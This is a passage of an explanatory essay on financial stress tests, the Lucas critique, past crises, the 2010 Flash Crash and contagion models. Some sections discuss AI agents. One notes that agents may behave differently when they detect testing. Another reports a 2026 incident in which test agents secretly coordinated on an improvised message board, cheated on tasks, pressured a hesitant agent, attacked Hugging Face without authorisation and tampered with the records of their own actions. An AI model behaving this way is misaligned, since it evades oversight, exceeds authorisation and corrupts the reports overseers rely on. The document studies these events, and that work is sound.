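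The Federal Reserve adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 (Bao) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that from 2028 a bank's requirement will depend on the average of its last two results, which should help to halve the yearly swings in requirements. It adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and that the one that causes the larger loss will count. The same rule led the firm in the example with A and B to divide its money equally, but two shocks cover few of the ways a trading portfolio can lose money.

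Bao also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, who wants the test to stop setting capital requirements and become a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. Banks would then have much less reason to game it, but they would also lose a strong reason to hold capital, and getting banks to hold capital is the test's best-supported benefit.

### AI agents that learn about the test

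A bank needs skilled staff to work out which portfolio the supervisor's models favour. An AI agent instructed to maximise profit after the cost of capital could find that portfolio by trial and error, without being told to game the test. If several firms' agents learned from the same published scenarios, they might well choose the same portfolio.

A supervisor can also measure how knowing a scenario changes an AI agent's behaviour by running one copy with the published scenario and another without it, then comparing how much they sell. The same test isn't possible with a person, who can't forget a scenario after reading it. An agent keeps the same decision rule unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions, although it may act differently after reading about a new scenario. The supervisor would have to repeat the measurement after each retraining, because the new version may have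 learned from the test documents.

A more basic problem arises if the agent can tell it is being tested. Breeden cites evidence from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, that some models behave differently in testing than in real life. The measurement could then be wrong from the start, whereas the Lucas critique concerns behaviour that changes after a policy changes. Suppose 400 agents sell a quarter less in a test than in the market, so that the tester measures f as 0.0015 when it is really 0.002. The tester would predict that a 5 per cent shock grows to a 12.5 per cent fall, but the actual fall would be 25 per cent. Making the test look like ordinary trading might reduce the error, but the tester would need a way to check that the agents had not noticed the test.

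In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier (2026) describes a wider imbalance in which AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. He calls this "asymmetric understanding". It differs from a seller knowing more than a buyer about a used car, because both of them describe the car in the same terms, whereas an AI agent may act on patterns that its human counterparty could not follow even with full access to the agent's data.

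This undermines Lucas's remedy. Lucas thought outsiders could predict people's responses only if both sides had a common view of the shocks ahead, so he concluded that policymakers should announce clear rules and explain them. In Brunnermeier's scenario there is no common view, so an announcement would help the agents predict the central bank without helping the central bank predict the agents. Brunnermeier therefore suggests simpler and blunter rules, less open communication and, where unpredictability is useful, genuine randomness. He also wants a stress scenario that accounts for AI's role in the market.

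Brunnermeier presents these ideas as speculative preparation for an extreme case, and he thinks AI's benefits probably outweigh its dangers. His argument is a stronger objection to predicting a particular trade than to measuring an average response. A tester who can't explain why an agent sells can still record how much it sells across thousands of price falls, if the agent behaves normally while the tester watches.

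### How far the critique reaches

Lucas thought β would stay fairly stable even when policy changed other quantities in his model, because it depends partly on technical matters such as how well goods keep in storage. Some quantities that stress tests measure are similarly stable. If an exchange's computers fail above 10,000 orders a second, they will fail above that rate whatever traders know about the test. An overload test can find this limit, but it can't measure how likely traders are to reach it.

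Contracts change more easily than computers but less easily than habits. Suppose a fund holds £100 million of an asset under a contract that requires it to pay any fall in value in cash by the next day. After a 5 per cent fall it owes £5 million, which a tester can work out without knowing the fund's trading strategy. The tester can also add up these payments across all funds and compare the total with the cash available. The critique applies at the next step, when a fund short of cash must choose what to sell. It also applies between tests, since the fund may shrink its position or negotiate different terms. Testers can observe these choices afresh by running exercises that let participants respond, though participants may also adapt to the exercise.

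The critique does not affect the arithmetic of the selling loop either. Agents may change f when the rules change, but the fall still has no limit if Nf reaches 1. The critique therefore only slightly weakens a claim about what kind of failure is possible, but it weakens an estimate of the failure's size much more.

Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour varies with the rules instead of treating it as constant. This is hard to do for banks because supervisors have changed the rules only a few times, and other conditions changed at the same time. But a tester could run the same AI agent under ten versions of a capital rule and measure f under each.

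## What stress tests had shown before past financial crises

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) stress tested whole banking systems for years before the 2008 crisis. On 19 August 2008, the IMF reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed less than two months later. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, quote the Icelandic report and say they know of no system-wide test in any country that identified the growing dangers before the crisis.

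### Forty-three banking crises

In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann studied 43 banking crises in 30 countries, going back to 1974, to find out whether 2008 was an exception. They built a simple test for each crisis, using only data from before it began, rather than collecting the tests supervisors had run. Their model predicted GDP growth from its own recent values. They found the largest amount by which growth had ever fallen short of the model's prediction and applied a shock of that size a year before the crisis. They then compared the drop in growth in the test with the actual drop.

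| Crises | Number | Scenario milder than reality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007 and 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of growth above 2% | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of growth below 2% | 14 | 36% |

The scenarios did worst after good years, which is when a supervisor most needs a warning.

In 28 of the 43 crises the model also broke down, meaning that growth departed from its usual pattern for at least a year. This result partly overlaps with the first, because a year of very bad shocks looks much like a change in the underlying relation. But other quantities also moved in ways that past data did not suggest. Before August 2007, banks lending to one another for three months charged about 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more than the expected overnight rate. The gap later exceeded 3 percentage points. Alfaro and Drehmann doubt that anyone would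 have accepted a scenario with such a large gap beforehand.

The sample contains only crises and leaves out deep recessions that banks survived, so 67 per cent is not the share of all scenarios that turn out too mild. Supervisors can also choose a scenario more severe than the worst past shock. The result is strong evidence against basing a scenario's severity on a country's recent history, but weaker evidence against using scenarios at all.

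Alfaro and Drehmann also found that only slightly more than half of the crises followed a weak or unusually volatile economy. The standard stress test starts with a recession and estimates the banks' losses from it. In many crises, though, the banks got into trouble before output fell, the reverse of the order the test assumes.

### Why the tests gave no warning

Borio and colleagues argue that a financial system is unstable when a shock of ordinary size can bring it down. They say the models in use before 2008 had little or no feedback, and most assumed that losses grow roughly in proportion to the shock, so only an enormous shock could produce large losses.

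Crises tend to begin near the peak of a boom in credit and property, when borrowers are still repaying their loans, asset prices are high and market measures of risk are low. Banks therefore look healthy when they are tested, and this is when their managers are least inclined to believe a harsh scenario.

New financial products add to the difficulty because they have no history. To illustrate this, Borio and colleagues treated securities backed by pools of loans as ordinary company bonds with the same credit rating, a common assumption before the crisis. They then assumed the worst default rates on record, essentially those of the Great Depression, and price falls three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. Actual prices still fell much further for every rating except the highest. The Swiss bank UBS made a related mistake. Its models treated its partly hedged mortgage securities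 as carrying no net risk, so UBS would have found nothing wrong even if it had used the actual crisis as its scenario.

Once a crisis has begun, most of these problems shrink. Supervisors know roughly where the losses are, the banks already look weak, and people take severe scenarios seriously. Borio and colleagues therefore think stress tests give poor early warning but are useful for deciding how much capital banks need and which banks to close. They also credit the tests with making economists, supervisors and risk managers work from a common set of figures.

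They would like models with more feedback, but they doubt that supervisors can get it by asking firms how they would respond and then repeating the calculation. Firms may have reasons to misreport, and their own models may be wrong. This is a serious objection to running the test in rounds.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Some of the failures of 2008 had simpler causes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee a large share of American mortgages, had to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year stress scenario. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reports that both companies comfortably exceeded this requirement in all 24 quarters it applied, from 2002 to mid-2008. The government took control of them in September 2008 and eventually put in $187.5 billion.

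House prices in the scenario fell 11 per cent from peak to trough, while actual prices fell 18 per cent. The scenario also had prices rising for the first ten quarters, the period when a new mortgage's risk of default is growing. But a harsher scenario would not have fixed the regulator's model. The regulator had estimated it from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lenders had since changed whom they lent to. When Frame and colleagues gave the model the true path of house prices and interest rates, it still predicted two-year default rates of about 0.5 per cent for 2007 and 2008, compared with actual rates of 2 to 2.5 per cent.

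Re-estimating the same model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors during the housing bust. In the old data, a borrower whose loan began at more than 90 per cent of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan began at less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008, the updated estimate was 16 times. The regulator's own version never showed a shortage of capital. An updated model with credit scores and a few other facts about borrowers would have shown one about a year before the takeover. If the regulator had also known the path house prices would take, it would have seen the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover.

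The law required the regulator to publish the whole model, and Frame and colleagues suggest that this made the model too cumbersome to change. Disclosure can cause this problem even if nobody games the test.

None of these repairs adds feedback, which counts against the idea that the tests of 2008 failed only because they ignored interaction. However, the actual path of house prices already included any effect of foreclosures and tighter lending, and nobody knew that path in 2006. The test also covered only existing mortgages, while mortgages made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage.

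### Interest rates before March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. American stress tests had mostly assumed that rates would fall. In the severe scenario of the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), short-term rates stay near zero and the yield on ten-year government bonds drops to 0.75 per cent. In the severe scenario of its *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023), published a month before the failure, short-term rates fall to near zero and the ten-year yield falls by nearly 3.25 percentage points. The law firm Davis Polk notes that SVB's bond portfolio would lose 6.1 per cent of its value for each one-point rise in rates. By the same rule, the 2023 scenario would have raised the portfolio's value by about 20 per cent.

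The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test included rising interest rates in a separate shock for banks with large trading businesses. In 2023 it added an inflation shock for the very largest banks, though this did not affect their capital requirements. One scenario in its *2015 Supervisory Scenarios for Annual Stress Tests Required under the Dodd-Frank Act* had come much closer to what happened, with short-term rates climbing to 5.25 per cent and depositors moving their money to places that pay more. The Federal Reserve (2015) calculated that this would lower the combined capital ratio of 31 banks from 11.9 to 10.8 per cent. The deep recession in the same year's test lowered it to 8.2 per cent, as ABF Journal reported, so rising rates looked less dangerous. The Federal Reserve reduced the number of scenarios after a 2018 law loosened the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's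 *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023).

A better scenario in 2022 would not have tested SVB, because the bank was not due to take its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. Even if SVB had been tested, a better scenario might not have helped much. In *Stress Testing*, his testimony to Congress, Feldberg (2024) cites an analysis by Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group. Covas argued that higher rates would also have raised SVB's interest income, offsetting part of the loss. Feldberg thinks Covas has a point, and prefers an international standard that flags a bank if a change in rates would reduce the value of its equity too much. SVB's own filing for 2021 estimated that a rise of two percentage points would reduce that value by 35 per cent.

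Starting in July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its internal test of whether it had enough cash for a crisis. The Federal Reserve found that management responded partly by switching to milder assumptions.

### What a better scenario can repair

These cases involve different faults, although critics often cite them together as proof that scenarios don't work. A scenario can be too mild, like the 11 per cent fall in house prices, or it can test the wrong risk, like falling interest rates for a bank that loses money when rates rise. Even when the scenario is reasonable, the model can leave out feedback.

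Testers can make a scenario harsher if it is too mild, but banks must then hold more capital, which is costly. Frame and colleagues point out that a scenario extreme enough to rule out failure altogether might cost more than it saves.

Making a scenario more severe does not help if it is the wrong kind of scenario. A steeper fall in rates would have made SVB look even safer. Feldberg recommends running several different scenarios, although someone still has to think of the right one. The Federal Reserve tried this in 2024 by adding exploratory scenarios. JD Supra's *Stress Test Results Keep Risk Management Capabilities in Focus* reports that the harsher of the two exploratory economic scenarios lowered banks' combined capital ratio by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 in the main scenario. The main reason to run both is that similar totals can hide large differences between banks.

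A new scenario can mask missing feedback in a model but can't fix it. A tester who suspects a selling loop can replace the 5 per cent shock with a 25 per cent one, which gives the right fall for the 400 agents in the worked example. If the market then grows to 450 agents, the same bad news causes a 50 per cent fall, and the tester can't learn from the scenario that 25 per cent is out of date. To find that out, the tester needs a model, or an exercise, in which participants respond to one another. Better scenarios don't correct outdated estimates either, as the mortgage model shows.

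### The case for the buffer

Defenders of stress tests have a good argument even if they accept most of this record, because capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it. On this view, a test only has to be severe enough to make banks hold a sensible amount of capital.

The pandemic of 2020 is the best evidence for this. The stress test published that June assumed a severe recession, with no pandemic, in which American unemployment rose from 3.5 to 10 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2022* (2022). The actual rate had already passed 14 per cent in April. But banks had far more capital than before 2008, which the Federal Reserve (2022) attributes to a substantial build-up since the financial crisis. Their combined capital ratio was 11.9 per cent in 2014 and 12.4 per cent at the end of 2021, so it was probably around 12 per cent when the pandemic began. No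 large American bank failed, but governments and central banks gave households, companies and markets enormous support, and nobody knows how the banks would have done without it.

Capital can also weaken a feedback loop, because a firm with plenty to spare does not have to sell when prices drop. If half of the 400 agents in the worked example had enough capital not to sell, Nf would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the 5 per cent shock would end at 8.3 per cent instead of 25. The benefit depends on how the capital rule works, because a bank that must restore a ratio of capital to assets can do so by selling assets or lending less, which strengthens the loop. Borio and colleagues therefore advise setting targets in a crisis as amounts of money rather than ratios.

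Defenders also point to the American test of 2009, which covered the 19 largest banks during the crisis. American Banker's *How the stress tests have reshaped banking supervision* reports that nine of them needed no additional capital. Feldberg, who was then a Federal Reserve analyst covering several of the banks, says publishing the results calmed the market's worst fears. Frame and colleagues agree that people found the test credible, but they consider it critical that the US Treasury stood ready to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. The episode is good evidence for a stress test backed by public money, but weaker evidence for a test on its own.

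Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held more capital than the rules required in every year from 2017 to 2022, but it failed because depositors wanted their money at once. Capital covers losses, but it does not turn long-dated bonds into cash by the next morning. A bank run is an interaction failure in which each depositor has a reason to withdraw because others are withdrawing, so the outcome depends on more than the size of the loss.

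### Systems with no capital to hold

If AI agents trade on behalf of a bank, the bank's capital absorbs their losses like any others. As with the loan-backed securities, the agents are hard to test because there is no record of how large numbers of them behave in a crisis. Testers may be tempted to use figures from human traders or older trading programs instead, much as analysts used figures from company bonds to assess the securities. Past tests also suggest that testing will become more useful after the first small failures, when people know which feedback loops to look for.

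AI agents that run a power grid or a hospital's schedule may have nothing that works like capital. They can have reserves, such as spare generators, trained staff or a delay before an order takes effect, but each helps only against certain failures. Stress testing began in engineering, as Borio and colleagues note, and engineers face the same limit. The Millennium Bridge was more than strong enough to carry its crowd, but it still swayed sideways.

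Suppose a company's AI agents process 10,000 payments an hour, and it keeps enough staff to handle the 1,000 most urgent ones by hand. The staff can cover those urgent payments whether the agents stop because of a faulty update, a power cut or a loop in which they wait for one another. If the agents instead react to one another by sending thousands of wrong payments, the staff can't get the money back. The company would need a limit on outgoing payments or a way to reverse them, and it would have to know about this kind of failure in advance to have either ready.

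## Whether algorithmic flash crashes were foreseen

Like the payments company, a market regulator can prepare for an interaction failure only if someone has already thought of it. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, investigated it together. Their staff published the main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

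### Thirty-six minutes in May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors can use it to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market without selling their shares. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, said investors were already nervous that day about bad economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

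At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program set to target 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
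| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls a further 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The price fall spread to ordinary shares because traders who had bought E-minis cheaply were selling shares to offset them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

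In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the exchange's records to sort more than 15,000 E-mini accounts by how they traded. Sixteen of them bought and sold constantly but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. These fast traders made up 34 per cent of trading on the three days before the crash and 29 per cent on the day itself. A larger group of slower market makers never held more than 1,500 contracts, so neither group could absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

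The fund's 9 per cent rule made this worse because it tied selling to trading volume, which can be high even when there are few buyers. The official report found that in the last 14 seconds before the pause, fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. Under the rule, those trades required the fund to sell about 2,430 more contracts over the next minute, although hardly anyone had taken on more risk.

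The fund had sold 75,000 contracts once before in the previous year. According to the official report, it used a mixture of manual and automated trading for that sale, took account of price, and needed more than five hours. It therefore sold fewer than 250 contracts a minute on average, compared with about 3,750 on 6 May. A tester whose scenario specified only that "a fund sells 75,000 contracts" could have cited the earlier sale as proof that the market would cope.

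### What people still dispute

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that its markets had functioned properly and its safeguards had operated as designed. It meant this as a defence, but the statement is also consistent with an interaction failure.

CME Group also disputed that the fund's sale was large enough to matter. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's trading and less than 9 per cent of trading while the fund was selling. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* adds that about 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m. But a share of total trading is a poor measure when fast traders are passing contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The fund had sold about 35,000 by 2:45 p.m. Subtracting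 its sales would eliminate the gap, although others would have acted differently without them.

Analysts also disagree about how the fund sold. The market data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately, and instead waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the fund's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in the normal link between E-mini prices and those of a large fund that tracks the same index. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the official report had not mentioned, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, and said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

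Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", and this still seems right. The fund's sale probably set off the crash, but a similar sale had done no harm before. The crash also required a thin market and traders who could hold only small positions.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during Thursday's crash as it had from Monday to Wednesday. Someone with the records for those three days could have estimated in advance how these traders would respond on Thursday and how few contracts they would hold. The slower market makers were less predictable because their pattern changed. Kirilenko and colleagues caution that prices and holdings affect each other, so the figures don't show which caused which. They are still evidence that ordinary days can reveal how some traders behave in a crash.

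### What people had published beforehand

The general danger was familiar from 1987. Many large investors then used portfolio insurance, a rule for selling index futures as prices fell to limit their losses. If enough investors follow such a rule, their selling lowers prices and triggers more selling, as in the worked example. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6 per cent. How much of the fall was due to portfolio insurance is still debated.

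Sanford Grossman had described the problem that August in a working paper, *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility of Program Trading and Dynamic Hedging Strategies* (1987). When investors buy insurance contracts, the price of the contracts reveals the demand for protection. If they plan to sell later instead, no price reveals their plans, so potential buyers do not know how much money to keep ready. Grossman concluded that these sales would be harder for the market to absorb and that prices could become more volatile, but he did not say how far prices would fall or when.

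In response to the 1987 crash, the CFTC (1988) studied the role of index futures in the decline, and American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers. By 2010 the first of these applied when the Dow fell 10 per cent, but it had no effect after 2:30 p.m. On 6 May the Dow was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point, at around 2:47. Regulators had prepared for the right kind of failure, but the fall was slightly too small and slightly too late in the day to trigger the circuit breaker.

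Another event that closely resembled the 2010 Flash Crash occurred in August 2007, although it lasted days and hardly showed in the market indices. Several hedge funds that choose shares by formula lost heavily. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see the funds' accounts, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losers and sells its winners. It lost almost 7 per cent in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. They inferred that one large fund had sold quickly, causing losses at funds with similar holdings, which then sold too. In a second paper a year later, they found signs that market makers had also cut back their trading.

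Four months before the Flash Crash, the SEC published its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) and invited comments on fast trading. It asked whether many fast firms might follow similar strategies, lose money together and cause large swings in prices. This did not happen on 6 May, when the fast traders kept their holdings small. The SEC also asked whether their orders might disappear when other investors needed them most. This was closer to what happened, although fast traders in E-mini futures kept trading and only stopped increasing their holdings.

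In *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (March 2010), Carol Clark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago warned of a different danger, the losses a faulty program or a mistaken order could cause before anyone stopped it. Compliance Week reported in May 2010 that regulators had found no evidence that a mistyped order set off the Flash Crash. But the danger Clark described was real. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

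Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, has claimed to have foreseen a crash of this type. The claim appears to rest on *Networked Governance in the Financial Markets*, a briefing paper for the British government. His citation gives only the year 2010, which does not establish that he wrote the relevant passage before the crash on 6 May. Even if he did, a general warning about fast, automated markets would have anticipated the kind of failure but not this particular crash.

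| Source | Kind | Conditions | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman, August 1987 | Yes | Partly: hidden plans to sell, too few ready buyers | No | No |
| Khandani and Lo, 2007 and 2008 | Yes, but over days | Partly: similar holdings, retreating market makers | No | No |
| SEC, January 2010 | Asked as a question | Partly: similar strategies, vanishing orders | No | No |
| Clark, March 2010 | A different kind | No | No | No |

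The five-second pause is better evidence of foresight than any of these papers. CME Group had built it to stop a chain of automatic sell orders when there were too few buy orders, and had set it to trigger if the chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. Its designers therefore knew the kind of failure to expect and an important condition for it. They did not need to predict the date, because the exchange's computers would check for the condition all day.

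### Hindsight and the warnings that failed

These grades may be too generous, because a warning seems clearer to a reader who knows what happened next. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone how likely each ending had looked from the facts. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who were told none did.

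Grossman's paper can be misread in the same way. He wrote about investors who sell because prices have fallen, while the fund in 2010 sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. A reader in April 2010 could have learned from him that hidden selling is dangerous, but would have had no reason to look for a 9 per cent rule.

Twelve days after the crash, regulators published a preliminary report that still had six main working hypotheses and findings, according to Compliance Week. Since investigators with trading records could not settle on a mechanism by the middle of May, it would be surprising if someone had known it in April, before the crash.

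Warnings that come to nothing are easy to forget. Suppose commentators publish 50 different warnings about markets each year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of matching something that happens in the next twelve months. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, so in most years somebody would look prescient even if nobody had any insight. Judging a forecaster requires a dated list of all their warnings and the point at which each would count as wrong. Clark's warning had no such point, so the 29 months before Knight Capital's loss could not count against it.

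### Simulating the whole market

Cliff's more important contribution came after the crash, in *The Global Financial Markets* (2011), which he wrote with Linda Northrop, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, for a British government review of computer trading. They argued that financial markets are what Northrop and other engineers call ultra-large-scale systems. Nobody designs or controls such a system as a whole. Its owners have conflicting aims and keep replacing parts while it runs, and at any moment some part is failing.

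Cliff and Northrop feared that people who run these systems grow used to warning signs, an idea they borrowed from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and came to treat it as normal because the shuttle had always returned. People may likewise come to treat a crash as normal if the market recovers in half an hour. But Cliff and Northrop pointed out that if prices had collapsed just before the 4 p.m. close, American markets would have shut before prices could recover, and traders in Asia would have started their day with those prices.

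As a remedy, they proposed that governments build simulations of entire markets, as engineers do for aircraft and forecasters do for the weather. Regulators could run a simulated market many times from different starting points, estimate how often it collapses, and test a new rule before introducing it. Unlike a bank stress test scenario, such a simulation could produce a crash that nobody had written into it.

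The main difficulty is that traders, unlike air, may change their strategies in response to being simulated, as Lucas's argument would suggest. The evidence from 2010 is mixed on how much this matters. A modeller could have copied the fast traders' behaviour from three ordinary days. But the simulation would have produced this crash only if the modeller had allowed a large seller to ignore price, and the fund that did so in 2010 had behaved quite differently in its previous large sale. Modellers have since reproduced the Flash Crash in simulations, but they knew in advance what they were trying to reproduce.

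Didier Sornette and Susanne von der Becke reviewed the subject for the same government project in *Crashes and High Frequency Trading* (2011). They saw flash crashes as a fast version of an old phenomenon. In their view, feedback among traders slowly makes a market unstable until almost any event can set off a crash, so identifying the trigger explains little. They expected more flash crashes as computers came to trade more kinds of assets and linked them more closely. They made this forecast without knowledge of later crashes, and specified the kind of failure and one condition for it, but not a market, a size or a year.

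Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar and quickly recovered most of the loss. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements reported in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) that it had found no single cause. Few people were trading at that hour, some firms had to sell pounds to cover options they had sold, and automatic orders added to the selling. The committee described the event as one more in a series. This kind of failure and the danger of quiet hours were therefore already well known, but nobody had forecast the size or date of this one.

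Experience with safeguards did not fully carry over either. CME Group had paused E-mini trading, which appears to have stopped that crash, and it also paused sterling futures as the pound fell. But most currency trading takes place elsewhere, and some firms relied on the futures price to set their own prices. The committee thought the pause may have led these firms to withdraw, leaving even fewer buyers. The pause may therefore have deepened the fall.

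### The message board of July 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 raises the same question for AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, many of them communicated through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

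METR, which evaluates AI models, conducted its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. The counts are approximate, partly because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes.

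Many of the agents had tasks with no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they thought the automatic scorer would also check their method. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so they gained nothing.

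This was only partly an interaction failure. The agents were willing to cheat before they had any contact with one another, which a test of a single agent could have revealed, but the scale of the cheating depended on that contact. METR found that agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task if the results would help the rest. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The contact also undermined the test as a measurement, because the runs of agents that share discoveries are no longer independent trials.

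OpenAI had more warning than anyone had before the Flash Crash. The first message on the agents' message board dates from 12 May, during training, and in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to a message board but decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team's repairs happened to wipe the board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had built another board. OpenAI says the leaders of the response had not known about the board or understood what the messages meant.

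People at OpenAI had seen this kind of failure on a small scale in their own systems about six weeks before the attack. They also had records of which tasks no model had solved, though OpenAI says its later investigation found the link between those tasks and the board. The company has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It is harder to judge whether the staff on duty in June made a bad decision, because that depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

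The size of the incident surprised even people who already knew about the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, listed her mistaken assumptions in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or several started by a single agent, with perhaps an occasional note between them, and had assumed that they wanted to steal answers. She did not expect them to make sacrifices for one another or to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the agents METR examined had tampered with their records on a small scale.

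A list of one's own errors is more credible than a claim to have been right, because people have little to gain from inventing one. In that post, at the end of August 2026, Cotra also forecast that within six months the most capable agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her forecast is more specific about timing than any of the warnings before the Flash Crash, but it is about what agents could do, so six months without an incident would not prove her wrong.

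## Network models of contagion and the reactions they leave out

On OpenAI's message board, one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did, and nobody had a map of which agents were reading which others. Debts between banks are easier to map because each has an amount, a borrower and a lender. Economists can use a map of these debts to calculate contagion, the spread of losses from one firm to others through the links between them. Their models describe the debts precisely but usually assume that nobody reacts to the losses.

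### Solving for every payment at once

Suppose firm A owes B 10, and B owes C 10. A has only 6, and B has assets worth 3 besides its claim on A. A pays 6. B then has 9 and pays all of it, so C loses 1. A fell short by 4, but B's own assets absorbed 3 of that.

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, turned this reasoning into a general model. Each firm pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

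payment by a firm = min(its debts, its own assets + the payments it receives)

The owners of a firm that can't pay in full get nothing, and its creditors share what there is in proportion to their claims.

A chain of debts is easy to work through from one end, but debts can also run in circles. Suppose A owes B 10, B owes 5 each to A and C, and A and B each have 2 of their own. A's payment depends on B's, and B's depends on A's. If B paid in full, A would have 7 to pass on, leaving B with 9 to split equally between A and C. B's shortfall then cuts A's payment to 6.5, which cuts B's total payment to 8.5, and so on until A pays 6 and B pays 8. C receives 4 of the 5 it is owed.

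Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and, under mild conditions, is unique. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), a later paper, shows that the only exception is a network in which no firm has any cash. For example, if A and B owe each other 10 and have nothing else, they could consistently both pay 10 or both pay nothing.

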